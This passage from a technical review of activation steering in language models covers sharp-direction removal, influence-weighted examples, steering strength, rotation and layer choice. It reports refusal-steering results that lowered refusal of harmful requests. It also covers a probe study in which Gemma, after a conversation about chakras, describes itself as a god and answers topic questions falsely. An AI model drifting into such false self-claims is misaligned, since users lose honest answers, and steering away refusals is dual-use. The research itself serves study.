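H_steer = α² × average over prompts of [ G + Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ) ∇²zⱼ ]

Here zⱼ is the logit of token j, and yⱼ is 1 for the target token and 0 for all others. The first term is G averaged over the prompts. The second term multiplies the slope of the loss with respect to each logit by the second derivatives of that logit. It would be zero if the model already gave the target token a probability of 1. Unlike G, it can be negative, so the loss may curve downwards in some sharp directions.

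Azizi and colleagues say that the first term typically dominates. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) studied the same split for the weights of a 150-million-parameter language model. The largest eigenvalues of the unscaled matrix matched with and without the second term, which makes the claim plausible for activations too.

According to Azizi and colleagues, the later layers amplify a push along a sharp direction very differently from one input to the next, which is why a fixed vector sometimes backfires. A push along a flat direction should have a small but consistent effect.

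### Results on three models

The experiments covered sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, at three layers in each model, for 36 conditions in total. The sharp directions accounted for between 1 and 5 per cent of the steering vector's squared length. Removing them shortened the vector by less than 3 per cent, and its cosine similarity with the original stayed above 0.974.

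They also steered with the removed part alone. The token for the opposite behaviour was then more likely than the target token on 53 to 100 per cent of inputs, depending on the condition. They conclude that the sharp directions work against the intended behaviour.

On open-ended text, the cleaned vector scored better than the original in all 25 conditions tested (nine for sentiment, ten for sycophancy and six for refusal). The size of the improvement varied a lot. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the score for Mistral at layer 13 rose from 0.67 to 0.97. In a repeat of the sycophancy test with 200 answers per condition, the estimated probability of correcting a misconception rose by between 0.011 and 0.089.

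On refusal of harmful requests, the original vector was meant to make refusals more common but often made them rarer:

| Model | Unsteered | CAA | After sharp removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |
| Mistral, layer 12 | 52% | 68% | 88% |

The Mistral figures come from a language model acting as judge. A keyword search gave an unsteered refusal rate of only 12 per cent because it missed refusals with unexpected wording. Each figure is based on 50 answers, so its standard error is up to 7 percentage points, but most of the differences are far larger.

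Sharp removal can improve on CAA without improving on the unsteered model. On sycophancy, the original vector made the models less honest, and sharp removal reduced the damage. When Azizi and colleagues varied the number of directions removed for Llama at layer 14, removing five gave the best honesty score, 0.765, which was the same as without steering. Removing 25 gave 0.698, which was worse than CAA.

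The reported drop in curvature, by a median factor of 4, is the largest eigenvalue divided by the sixteenth largest, so it isn't a measured change either. The cleaned vector's curvature can't exceed the sixteenth eigenvalue. But the original vector's curvature would equal the largest eigenvalue only if the vector pointed exactly along the sharpest direction, and at least 95 per cent of its squared length lies elsewhere. With a ratio of 4 and a share of 5 per cent, the original vector's curvature is at most 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 times the sixteenth eigenvalue. The actual reduction could be large or small.

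### Does sensitivity explain the reversals?

The objections below are inferences from the definitions and figures that Azizi and colleagues published, not results of new experiments.

An input counts as wrong-way if the steered model gives the target token a lower probability than the opposite token, whatever the probabilities were before steering. Suppose steering raises the target from 0.10 to 0.25 and lowers its opposite from 0.40 to 0.30. Both probabilities have moved in the intended direction, but the input still counts as wrong-way. The rates of 53 to 100 per cent are therefore not comparable with the anti-steering rates from earlier work, which are based on changes from the unsteered model.

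Results for random vectors hint at the missing baseline. In most conditions, their wrong-way rates were between 60 and 86 per cent, although random vectors should rarely backfire because they lie mostly outside the sharp directions. On average, any given 15 of 4,096 dimensions contain only about 0.4 per cent of a random vector's squared length. The most likely reason for the high rates is that the models already preferred the opposite token on most inputs before steering. Of the 36 wrong-way rates for the sharp part, 19 are no higher than 86 per cent, the top of the usual range for random vectors.

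The highest rates are also hard to reconcile with the explanation. If the later layers amplified the sharp part erratically, it should help on some inputs and hurt on others. But on refusal in Llama, the rate was 100 per cent at all three layers, for 100 prompts at ten strengths each. The unsteered model may already have ranked the opposite token higher on all of these prompts, in which case we can learn little about the vector from the rate. Otherwise, the sharp part pushed consistently in the wrong direction, and reversing it should steer well.

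The curvature doesn't determine which sign of the eigenvector e is right, because −e is also an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The dominant term G is also the same for every target token, because it depends only on the model's predictions and their sensitivity.

In the simplest case, the sharp direction is the one that controls the behaviour. If the gap between the two logits in the model that can answer only Yes or No is twice the first coordinate of the activation, the only sharp direction is (1, 0). The steering vector (0.2, 1) has 3.8 per cent of its squared length in that direction and raises the gap by 0.4. Sharp removal leaves (0, 1), which has a cosine of 0.98 with the original vector but no effect on the answer. FishBack avoids this by holding the change in the concept fixed.

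Two older findings suggest that real networks may partly resemble this example. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports that from layer 3 of GPT-2 onwards, the loss is steeper along differences between real activations than along random directions. A difference-in-means vector is an average of such differences, so it should contain more than its share of sensitive directions, as it does in this example. *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (2024) cites evidence that the gradient with respect to a network's weights lies mostly along the few eigenvectors with outlying eigenvalues. If the same holds for steering, removing the most sensitive part should weaken a vector that points the right way and help one that points the wrong way. The gains on refusal and sycophancy fit that prediction, but the gains on sentiment don't, because CAA already worked there.

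### Sharp removal or a lower strength?

The refusal vector may have been applied too strongly rather than pointing in the wrong direction. Azizi and colleagues measured refusal at a strength of 5. In a separate test on harmless requests, the CAA vector at layer 10 of Qwen raised false refusals from 4 to 16 per cent at a strength of 1, and produced full refusals on 53 per cent of requests at a strength of 2. So the vector did push towards refusal at low strengths, as intended, though on different prompts.

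The results for the reversed vector point the same way:

| Refusal rate at strength 5 | Unsteered | CAA added | CAA subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 10 | 78% | 44% | 68% |
| Llama, layer 14 | 62% | 24% | 38% |

Adding the vector and subtracting it both lower refusals, whereas subtracting a vector that only had the wrong sign would raise them. In Qwen, the average drop for the two signs is 22 percentage points, and each sign differs from that average by only 12. In Llama, the figures are 31 and 7. Most of the drop therefore comes from the size of the push, not its sign.

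Azizi and colleagues also report that adding and subtracting the vector both do damage, which they attribute to its sharp part, the component to which the output is most sensitive. They may be right, but a lower strength might also fix the problem, because removing the sharp part at a fixed strength has partly the same effect as lowering the strength.

At a strength of 3, they measured a KL divergence of about 19 nats (units based on natural logarithms) between Llama's steered and unsteered predictions, which shows how strong the pushes were. Tokens typical of one distribution were on average e¹⁹, or about 180 million, times less likely under the other. Sharp removal cut the divergence to between a quarter and a third of that, which still left about 5 or 6 nats.

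Steering with the sharp part alone also gave about 19 nats. The researchers conclude from this that the sharp part, which makes up 2.6 per cent of the vector's squared length, accounts for essentially all of the gap. But they had rescaled it to the length of the whole vector, making it about six times as long as it is inside CAA, so the test shows only that a large push along these directions is destructive. The three- to fourfold drop after removing the sharp part is better evidence of its effect at its original length.

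It is also unclear how well the first token predicts the rest of the answer. The paper's target token for refusal is "I", as in "I can't help with that", but a helpful answer can also start with "I", as in "I'd be happy to". By this measure, the sharp part worked against refusal on 97 to 100 per cent of inputs in Qwen and Llama. But in the test on harmless requests, the same kind of vector made both models refuse 95 to 97 per cent of the time.

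The best argument for sharp removal is that it needs to change very little of the vector. In Qwen at layer 10, subtracting the single sharpest direction raised the refusal rate from 44 to 90 per cent, well above the unsteered rate of 78. If the subtraction only reduced the damage from steering, the rate would not exceed the unsteered level, so the remaining vector must push the model towards refusal. It remains unclear whether CAA at a strength of 1 or 2 would have done as well on these prompts.

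A better steering vector may not need its most sensitive part removed. Azizi and colleagues tested the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, which has a cosine of 0.20 or less with the CAA vector and about half the CAA vector's share in the sharp directions. It reached 100 per cent refusal without removal. In the same comparison, removal raised CAA's refusal rate from 92 to 100 per cent in Qwen and from 86 to 94 per cent in Llama.

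### What 40 iterations can find

The Lanczos algorithm finds the largest eigenvalues first. *How Sparse Can We Prune A Deep Network* (2023) notes that it can't compute zero eigenvalues accurately and misses very small ones, especially with few iterations. Meterez and colleagues give a rule of thumb that m iterations can resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. They add that the effective number of iterations is about m/2 if the matrix has both positive and negative eigenvalues. They used 1,200 iterations.

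For the steering Hessian, the rule gives a limit of 1/1,600 of the largest eigenvalue at 40 iterations, or 1/400 if negative eigenvalues matter. This application of the rule, and the conclusions drawn from it, are again inferences. Azizi and colleagues report 36 condition numbers (the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest), ranging from 50 to 3,727. Two exceed 1,600 and twelve exceed 400. The lower values are no more reliable, because the smallest of 40 estimates may not be close to the smallest of 4,096 eigenvalues. When Azizi and colleagues checked one condition, its condition number rose from 766 at 20 iterations to 1,488 at 80. The condition numbers show that some directions are much sharper than others, but their exact values depend on the number of iterations.

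The flat directions have the same problem. The algorithm returned 40 directions, which together span about 1 per cent of the space, and the flat directions are the 15 flattest of those. Some may not even be flat in the intended sense, because an unfinished search can return mixtures of very sharp directions whose upward and downward curvatures cancel. For example, if two eigenvalues are 100 and −100, the direction halfway between their eigenvectors has zero curvature.

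The steering vector's projection onto the flat directions, rescaled to full length, had the lowest wrong-way rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and behaviour. On sentiment in Qwen, this flat vector had no wrong-way results in 1,000 evaluations. But these figures are for the layer where the flat vector did best, and even there its wrong-way rate was above 50 per cent in four combinations. Random vectors are also nearly flat, because most of the space is, so flatness alone can't explain why the flat vector did better than they did.

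Sharp removal depends only on the largest eigenvalues, which seem well resolved. In the same check, the share of the vector's squared length in the sharp directions was 4.61 per cent at 40 iterations and settled at 4.78 per cent by 60. The number of prompts and the choice of target are larger sources of uncertainty. With a loss based on several tokens, the sharp directions for sycophancy in Llama overlapped substantially, but not completely, with the original ones. The average cosine was 0.61, compared with 0.08 for unrelated directions. The cleaned vectors still performed about equally well.

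### Weighting the examples instead

Curvature can also help choose which examples to build the intervention from. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, point out that averaging over all examples mixes strong expressions of a concept with weak ones. They give more weight to examples that would most increase the model's tendency to express the concept if it were trained on them a little more.

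To measure that tendency, they write sentence openings with two possible endings, one with the concept and one without. After "she looked out the window and saw an elegant tall", the endings might be "striding giraffe" and "soaring cloud". The gradient of the difference in log-probability, averaged over many such openings, gives a direction q in the space of the model's weights. The influence of an example z is then

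−qᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the ordinary training loss on z, and λ is a small constant that makes the inverse stable. K plays the same role for the weights as G does for activations, so it is large for changes to the weights that alter many predictions. Inverting it gives a high score to examples that would strengthen the concept without changing much else. K is far too large to compute exactly, so Dixon and colleagues approximate it from 100 Wikipedia extracts and use only part of each layer's weights.

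Each layer gets its own set of weights, calculated from the scores. Two existing methods, AcT and LinEAS, then use these weights. Both methods rescale and shift each coordinate of the activation, rather than adding a fixed vector, so that its distribution matches that of the target examples. AcT calculates the changes layer by layer, while LinEAS trains them jointly.

The clearest gains were in reducing toxic text. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25 per cent.

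| Method | Gemma-2-2B, toxic | Gemma, MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B, toxic | Llama, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 34.4% | 55.0% | 26.8% | 56.2% |
| AcT | 8.3% | 52.4% | 25.7% | 51.7% |
| AcT with influence weights | 3.1% | 43.8% | 17.7% | 27.6% |
| LinEAS | 9.5% | 52.0% | 10.1% | 55.4% |
| LinEAS with influence weights | 1.8% | 52.0% | 5.2% | 55.4% |

With LinEAS, the weights reduced toxicity without lowering MMLU scores. Toxicity fell less on two other sets of prompts, for example from 11.5 to 9.7 per cent in Llama. With AcT, the weights also reduced toxicity, but they lowered Llama's MMLU score to near chance.

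Influence-weighted AcT broke Llama when used to steer it toward concepts such as "church" or "balloon". The concept appeared in 3 per cent of Llama's texts, about as often as without steering, compared with 25 per cent under ordinary AcT. Llama's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 24 to about 185,000. On multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, the influence weights raised the probability that Gemma gave to true answers from 0.40 to 0.48, but the share of questions on which a true answer ranked first stayed at about 26 per cent.

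These results don't yet show that the curvature matters. Dixon and colleagues left comparing the methods at equal perplexity to future work. They found that a simpler method, weighting examples by how far their activations lie along the concept's direction, ranks the examples differently (the correlation is 0.32), but they didn't steer with the simpler weights. In the middle layers, the influence weights also reduced the effective number of examples from 1,000 to between 10 and 100. One fair control would use random weights that are equally concentrated, and another would set K to the identity.

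### Controls before using sharp removal

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) is a good template for such tests. Raj steered newer and older 7–8B models, including the three that Azizi and colleagues used, with ordinary CAA vectors and measured every effect as a change from the unsteered model. He compared each CAA vector with random vectors of equal length, vectors built from examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that caused the same off-target KL divergence. CAA did substantially better than all three controls. Someone considering sharp removal could adapt these comparisons as follows.

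1. Count reversals as changes from the unsteered model.
2. Compare the cleaned vector with CAA at several strengths, and match the two on off-target KL divergence. If CAA at a lower strength does as well, there is no need for the Hessian.
3. Remove a component of equal length along a random direction. Subtracting the projection onto 15 random directions removes too little, about 0.4 per cent of the squared length. To remove a share ε exactly, draw a random unit vector r perpendicular to v and subtract the projection onto u = √ε v/|v| + √(1−ε) r.
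4. Repeat this with more realistic random directions. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that random directions with the same covariance as real activations change the output more than fully random ones. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses differences between randomly paired activations as its strictest comparison, and reports that sensitivity can differ between directions by a factor of about 70. One draw is therefore not enough.
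5. Steer with the sharp part at the length it has inside the vector, once added and once subtracted. If the two effects are opposite and consistent across inputs, the sharp part carries a signal. If both damage the text, it is closer to the noise that Azizi and colleagues describe.
6. Score whole answers and general ability as well as the first token, and include the unsteered model in every comparison. A cleaned vector that only brings the model back to its unsteered score has no advantage over leaving the vector out.

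## Choosing the layer, the position and the strength

Lowering the strength might have repaired some of the vectors that sharp removal repaired, so the strength of an intervention should be chosen as carefully as its direction. Representation geometry gives a rough upper limit on that strength.

### How far a straight step can go

Start on a circle of radius 1 and move a distance t along the tangent. By Pythagoras, the new point is √(1 + t²) from the centre, so its distance from the circle is

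√(1 + t²) − 1 ≈ t²/2

This is 0.02 at t = 0.2 and 0.41 at t = 1, where the approximation gives 0.5. For a circle of radius R, the earlier estimate of t²/2R becomes κt²/2 in terms of the curvature κ = 1/R. Keeping the error below a tolerance ε therefore requires

t < √(2ε/κ)

Here t is the length of the push, |αv|. A sensible ε would be the typical distance of ordinary activations from the curve.

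If the ring of weekdays is scaled to radius 1, a tolerance of 0.1 allows a step of 0.45, about half the distance to the next day. This limit on step size matters only when there is no centroid to aim for. Most behaviours have none, and in those cases the curvature κ is usually unknown too.

The formula also assumes that the push follows the tangent exactly. A vector that tilts outwards by 10 degrees adds an error of about t sin 10°. At t = 0.2 this error is 0.035, larger than the 0.02 due to curvature. At small strengths, a slightly wrong direction therefore takes the activation further off the curve than curvature does.

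### Does leaving the surface do the damage?

Distance from the surface matters only if it harms the output. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, assume that it does. They define a validity D, between 0 and 1, that describes how reliably the later layers can process an activation, and assume that it decays as the activation leaves the manifold. For a strength α they use the formula

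D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)⁻ᵖ

where α₀ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold, L sets how far one can go before validity drops, and p sets how fast it drops. Positive and negative strengths each have their own α₀, L and p.

They then compare two answers to the same question, one that shows a trait and one that doesn't. Preference is the log-odds of the first answer over the second. Utility is the log-odds that the model gives either of the two answers rather than anything else. The predicted curves are

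preference = (aα + c) D(α) + b

utility = c′D(α) + b′

Preference should rise linearly with α while D is close to 1, which matches the range where Bigelow and colleagues found a constant shift in log-odds per unit of strength. As D falls, preference should level off or decline. In the simplest case, with α₀ = 0, c = 0 and p = 1, preference peaks at α = √L, where D is ½. If preference and utility share the same D, utility has already fallen halfway to its floor at that point, and increasing α further reduces both.

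Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on questions about psychopathy, power-seeking and ten AxBench concepts. R² was above 0.95 in most settings, but the preference curve has nine adjustable parameters, enough to fit many smooth shapes. A harder test is to fit the curve on training questions and use it unchanged on new ones. In this test, the R² for preference with difference-in-means vectors was between 0.75 and 0.99 in five of six cases. In the sixth, psychopathy in Gemma, it was −0.14, which is worse than always predicting the average.

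They also inferred D from the curves, without measuring how far the steered activations were from ordinary ones. Their measure of utility is narrow, because a fluent third answer would count as a loss.

The same shapes can arise without a manifold. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove that when the same vector v is added at every position with growing strength α, a standard transformer's output approaches a fixed distribution that depends only on v. Each layer rescales its input before using it, so the updates from later layers stay bounded while αv keeps growing. After the final rescaling, almost only the direction of v remains. The preference for one answer must therefore level off, and the model must lose its ability to answer the particular question. Comparing pushes of equal length that end at different distances from the manifold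 could separate this explanation from validity decay.

### Why a token can become likely and then unlikely

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analyse a simplified model with no layers between the steering and the softmax. They assume the model has learned its training data perfectly and that each concept is a separate set of tokens. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z in contexts with the steered concept minus its average in contexts without it. Adding the difference-in-means vector at strength α then multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)), and the softmax rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

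A token's probability rises as long as its M is above the current average of M, weighted by probability. Steering raises that average, so most tokens eventually fall behind. Suppose that a vector for joy gives M = 2 for "ecstatic", 1 for "happy" and 0 for everything else:

| Strength | happy | ecstatic | everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
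| 3 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.00 |

The total probability of joyful words keeps rising with steering strength, but at a strength of 5 the model outputs little except "ecstatic". An operator who tracks only that total would miss this collapse.

The theory also predicts that a small push will raise the cross-entropy (the model's average loss on ordinary text) by ½α² times the variance of M. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss. Doubling a small strength should therefore quadruple the increase in loss.

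Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts, such as joy, evil and coding. Token probabilities rose and fell as predicted. The cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero strength and levelled off at large strengths. The share of answers showing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, but sometimes dipped when punctuation became the most likely token. They recommend first finding the largest strength before the output collapses onto a few tokens or no longer depends on the prompt, and then picking the strength below that limit that shows the concept most often without raising cross-entropy by more than a set amount.

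### Flat regions and sudden jumps

In early layers, small pushes may have almost no effect, unlike the small but steady effects described so far. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations of two prompts at the last token after the first layer. They replaced one with each of 50 evenly spaced mixtures of the two and measured how far the last layer's activation moved. For unrelated prompts, it barely moved at first, then jumped, then barely moved again. They call the stretches where it barely moved stable regions. The softmax can't explain the jump, because they measured activations before it.

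For closely related prompts, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the smallest model's output changed steadily. The jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training, and untrained models showed none. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several model families, but not in Gemma. When they mixed activations after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B, the change was smoother but still had a clear jump in the middle.

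The staircase that Gupta and colleagues found around the weekday ring at layer 2 and its smoother form at layer 28 fit this picture. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports threshold-like behaviour in whole answers. Weak steering along single sparse autoencoder features had hardly any effect, strong steering produced nonsense or repetition, and at intermediate strengths most answers were either on topic or completely derailed. The threshold varied a lot between features. These results are weaker evidence for stable regions, because one sampled token can derail an answer even if the activations respond smoothly.

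Inside a flat region, the Jacobian is small and leaving the activation manifold may do no harm, so the step-size limit can be stricter than necessary. But a metric computed there does not show how close the region's boundary is. At the middle layers that Xu and colleagues steered, preference changed almost linearly with steering strength when the strength was small, which suggests that flat regions are mainly a problem for steering in early layers.

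### Rotating instead of adding

Adding a vector changes both an activation's direction and its length, or norm. *Angular Steering* (2025) instead rotates the activation within a plane chosen to contain the behaviour's direction, so the strength is an angle and the norm stays the same. *Angular Steering* argues that confining the change to two directions limits interference with other features, but this gives it no advantage over addition, which changes the activation along only one direction. *Selective Steering* (2026) builds on this method and applies the rotation only at selected layers.

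Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether keeping the norm fixed helps. They compared six methods on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using data on truthfulness, toxicity and two sets of sentiment data. The norm carried little information about these concepts, since linear probes worked about as well on activations rescaled to length one as on the originals, and probes that used only the norm were near chance.

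It still affected the quality of the text. Their most flexible method replaces an activation of length r with

βr (γs + √(1 − γ²) u)

where s is the unit steering vector, u is the unit vector along the rest of the activation, γ is the wanted cosine with s, and β scales the norm. With β = 1 the method is a pure rotation. At γ = 0.7, a β of 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity in every test. Allowing a modest increase in norm reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 and left the effect on the concept almost unchanged. The best value could be higher still, because 1.2 was the largest they tried.

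This result partly restores the case for plain addition. If the activation starts out perpendicular to s, adding enough of s to reach a cosine of 0.7 makes it 1.40 times as long, the same length the formula gives for β = 1.40. A β of 1.2 is about halfway between rotation and addition. At a cosine of 0.3, addition lengthens the activation by only 5 per cent, so the two methods hardly differ. The comparison gives no reason to expect strict rotation to outperform addition tuned to the same angle.

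Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for other information. But the later layers rescale the activation before using it, so lengthening it with β doesn't change the balance between the concept and the other information. It does make those layers' updates smaller relative to the activation. This may be why β helps, if the layers produce worse updates when the activation is strongly steered.

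### A different strength for each input

If the best strength differs between inputs, one can let the activation set it. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep a fixed unit vector d at each layer and add

(c·h + c₀) d

to the activation h. They learn c and c₀ for each layer by training the model to predict the text of about ten example answers, with all its own weights frozen. Their baseline adds αd with a single α for all layers, chosen by a search over several values.

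They tested both on 11 tasks in four models, with 50 held-out prompts per task. The table shows average scores in per cent for some of the tasks:

| Task | Tuned fixed strength | Learned strength |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 58.5 | 93.8 |
| Reasoning step by step | 42.0 | 76.0 |
| Translating | 43.3 | 65.0 |
| Positive sentiment | 86.0 | 87.5 |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 95.0 | 94.5 |
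| Ornate vocabulary | 81.8 | 77.0 |

A fixed strength was enough for tone and refusal, the kind of behaviour most steering work addresses. The large gains came on tasks where different parts of an answer need different steering. Tuning took about three minutes for the 7B and 8B models, compared with an hour or more for the search.

The table can't show that the gains come from matching the strength to the input, because the learned method also has a separate setting for each layer and trains on the example answers directly. Comparing it with a fixed strength per layer, trained on the same answers, isolates the effect of matching the strength to the input. Another adaptive method, which multiplies a tuned strength by a classifier's output, did about as well as the fixed strength.

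Surprisingly, random directions for d scored 72.4 per cent on average in Qwen2.5-7B when the strength was learned, more than the 65.1 per cent for real steering vectors at a tuned fixed strength. With a fixed strength, the random directions scored only 32.0 per cent. Real vectors with a learned strength scored highest, at 86.5 per cent. A learned strength depends on the activation, so it can carry information of its own, and the method works like a very small LoRA adapter. Success with this method is therefore poor evidence that d represents the concept.

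### Which tokens to steer

Most of these experiments steered every token, or every token after the prompt. Unlike a single fixed strength, a learned strength can vary within one answer. Hsu and colleagues used this to make one field of a structured answer more positive and another more negative, with the same vector for both fields at each layer.

One might also choose positions by how sharply the path from token to token turns. King and colleagues measure this curvature by averaging the last three angles. It predicted the model's uncertainty best in the middle layers, where paths are straightest, but even there the correlation was too weak to choose tokens by. They didn't test it as a way to choose positions.

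In their interventions, they pushed the current token's activation at a middle layer by a fifth of the distance to the next token's activation, in 300 random directions per token. They drew the directions from five sources: the whole space, a random plane, the main directions of variation in the data, the main directions of the text's own path, and the plane of that path's last two steps. More bending reliably went with more uncertainty only when the directions came from the last two sources.

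Part of this contrast follows from the geometry. To a first approximation, only the part of a push within the plane of the last two steps changes the angle between them. A push from the whole space lies mostly outside that plane, where it can change the uncertainty without changing the angle, and this weakens the correlation. King and colleagues matched the sources on the size of the change in angle, but this doesn't remove the effect.

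The direction of the relation is better evidence, since the relation could have averaged out to zero across tokens. So the pushes do change uncertainty, but the bending may not be the reason, because any push also changes what the activation represents. A useful control would be to push along the latest step, which changes the step's length but not the angle. In late layers of Pythia-2.8B, the relation reversed, and the pushes there scrambled the ranking of likely tokens.

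King and colleagues also trained small models from scratch with a penalty on path curvature. These models had similar validation loss but were slightly less uncertain, which supports a causal link between curvature and uncertainty. This doesn't help someone steering a model that is already trained.

### Which layer to steer

Several geometric measures vary with depth and could help choose a layer. Stable regions are a reason to avoid the earliest layers. FishBack's advantage faded at the deepest layers tested in the 8B models, and Azizi and colleagues' flat directions worked better at some layers than others. *Selective Steering* chooses layers by how well they discriminate. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that steering middle to late layers made the most likely tokens more closely related to the concept.

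There is no clear evidence that any geometric rule beats a plain sweep, which tries every layer and keeps the one that works best on validation inputs. A sweep also takes little compute when a single prediction is enough to measure the effect. With 32 layers, 5 strengths and 50 two-option questions, it takes 8,000 short model runs. Estimating FishBack's metric for the same questions and layers would take 448,000 partial forward passes, plus half as many backward passes. Tan and colleagues found that the best layer was nearly always the same across the datasets they rechecked, so one sweep may be enough for several behaviours. Geometry could still help by reducing the number of layers to try when each test requires long answers and human judges.

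### A procedure with stopping signs

1. Use prompts like those the model will meet, since examples in a prompt can change the strength it needs. Steer the same token positions as in the final application.
2. Build a vector at each layer and express the strength as the length of the push divided by the typical length of an activation, |αv|/|h|. The same α can be a large push at one layer and a small one at another.
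3. Start with a small push and double it repeatedly. At each setting, record the change in the logit gap for every input and the rise in cross-entropy on unrelated text.
4. Stop when fluency falls. Doubling a small strength should roughly quadruple the rise in cross-entropy, so a much faster rise is an early warning. Repetition, stray punctuation and answers that no longer depend on the prompt mean that the strength is already too high.
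5. Stop when the output jumps between neighbouring strengths, or when answers split into unaffected and derailed ones. Try smaller steps first. If the jump remains, a later layer will probably help more than a finer setting.
6. Stop when the effect reverses. If the gap starts to shrink on inputs where it had been growing, the push has gone too far. If it shrinks from the smallest strength onwards, the direction is wrong for those inputs and no positive strength will fix it.
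7. Among the settings that remain, take the smallest push that achieves the wanted change, and confirm it on whole answers to new prompts.
8. Compare the best strength for each input. If one value suits nearly all of them, a learned strength adds little. If the values differ widely, try a fixed strength per layer before one that depends on the input.

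## Checking whether the geometry holds in another context

People usually build a steering vector from short prompts and then use it in long conversations, other formats or other languages. A vector can pass every test on short prompts and still fail in these other settings, because activations also carry information about the preceding text. In one experiment, the same intervention had the opposite effect after a conversation.

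### Factuality over a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", with Yes and No correct equally often. They ran each question through the model twice, once followed by Yes and once by No, and recorded the activation at the answer token. This shows how the model represents both answers, regardless of which it would give.

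Let φ(q, a) be the probe's score for answer a to question q, which is higher the more factual the answer looks to the probe. The margin is

margin = Σ [ φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer) ]

summed over the questions. It is negative when the false answers score higher overall. A shift that affects both answers equally drops out. If the true answer scores 2 and the false one −2, and a conversation lowers both scores by 3, the probe now classes both as false, but the margin is still 4.

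They trained their first probe only on questions with no earlier text. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should reverse every answer, and gave it two examples. The probe's margin turned negative, as did that of a similar probe for ethical answers. The probe may therefore have tracked the expected answer, which is usually the true one. For the later experiments, they trained a second probe on general questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, and labelled the true answers as true in both cases.

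This probe was tested by replaying two conversations that Gemma had not produced. One was a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed positive throughout on general science questions, but in both conversations it turned negative on questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?"

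The model's own answers followed much the same pattern. The table shows the share that were correct:

| Questions about | No earlier text | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
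| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakras result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result because people disagree less about the right answers. The consciousness percentages are all multiples of 1/22, so that test may have had as few as 22 questions. If so, 36.4 per cent is not clearly different from guessing.

When Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the margin flipped as it had in the replay. When two copies of a model argued for and against being conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker. Stories had much less effect. The margin hardly moved after a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, and moved only somewhat more after one about a language model becoming conscious. After the chakras conversation, one extra exchange in which the model criticized its earlier answers brought the margin partway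 back.

The flips appeared at every layer where the probe worked reliably. They were somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4B version. Qwen3 14B also showed the flips on opposite day, but it answered only 52.2 per cent of the consciousness questions correctly without any conversation, so there was no baseline for the longer test. The researchers picked the layer partly by how well the probe handled general questions in these same conversations, which favours the finding that general questions kept their position. However, other layers showed the same ordering.

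### What the flip could mean

At least four explanations fit a negative margin:

- The probe never tracked factuality, only the answer that the context calls for.
- The direction encodes what the current role holds to be true.
- The direction keeps its meaning, and the statements move along it.
- The geometry itself changes, so that factuality now lies along another direction.

Some of these explanations can be true together. For example, if the direction encodes the view of the role the model is playing, changing the role will move statements along it. Lampinen and colleagues favour an explanation based on role play, which fits the swings during the argument and the weak effect of stories.

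The opposite-day control excludes a probe that reads only the expected answer. It can't separate truth from the role's view, because an assistant that reverses its answers on request is still playing a character who knows the right ones. A better test would use speakers for whom the three come apart, for instance on the shape of the Earth:

| Speaker | True answer | Speaker's view | Speaker's answer |
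|---|---|---|---|
| Honest assistant | round | round | round |
| Assistant told to lie | round | round | flat |
| Sincere flat-earther | round | flat | flat |
| Flat-earther told to lie | round | flat | round |

The existing probe was, in effect, trained only on the two assistants. We can test what it tracks by applying it to the two flat-earthers. If it scores "round" higher for both, it tracks truth. If it scores "flat" higher for both, it tracks the speaker's view. If it scores "flat" higher for the honest flat-earther and "round" higher for the lying one, it tracks the answer.

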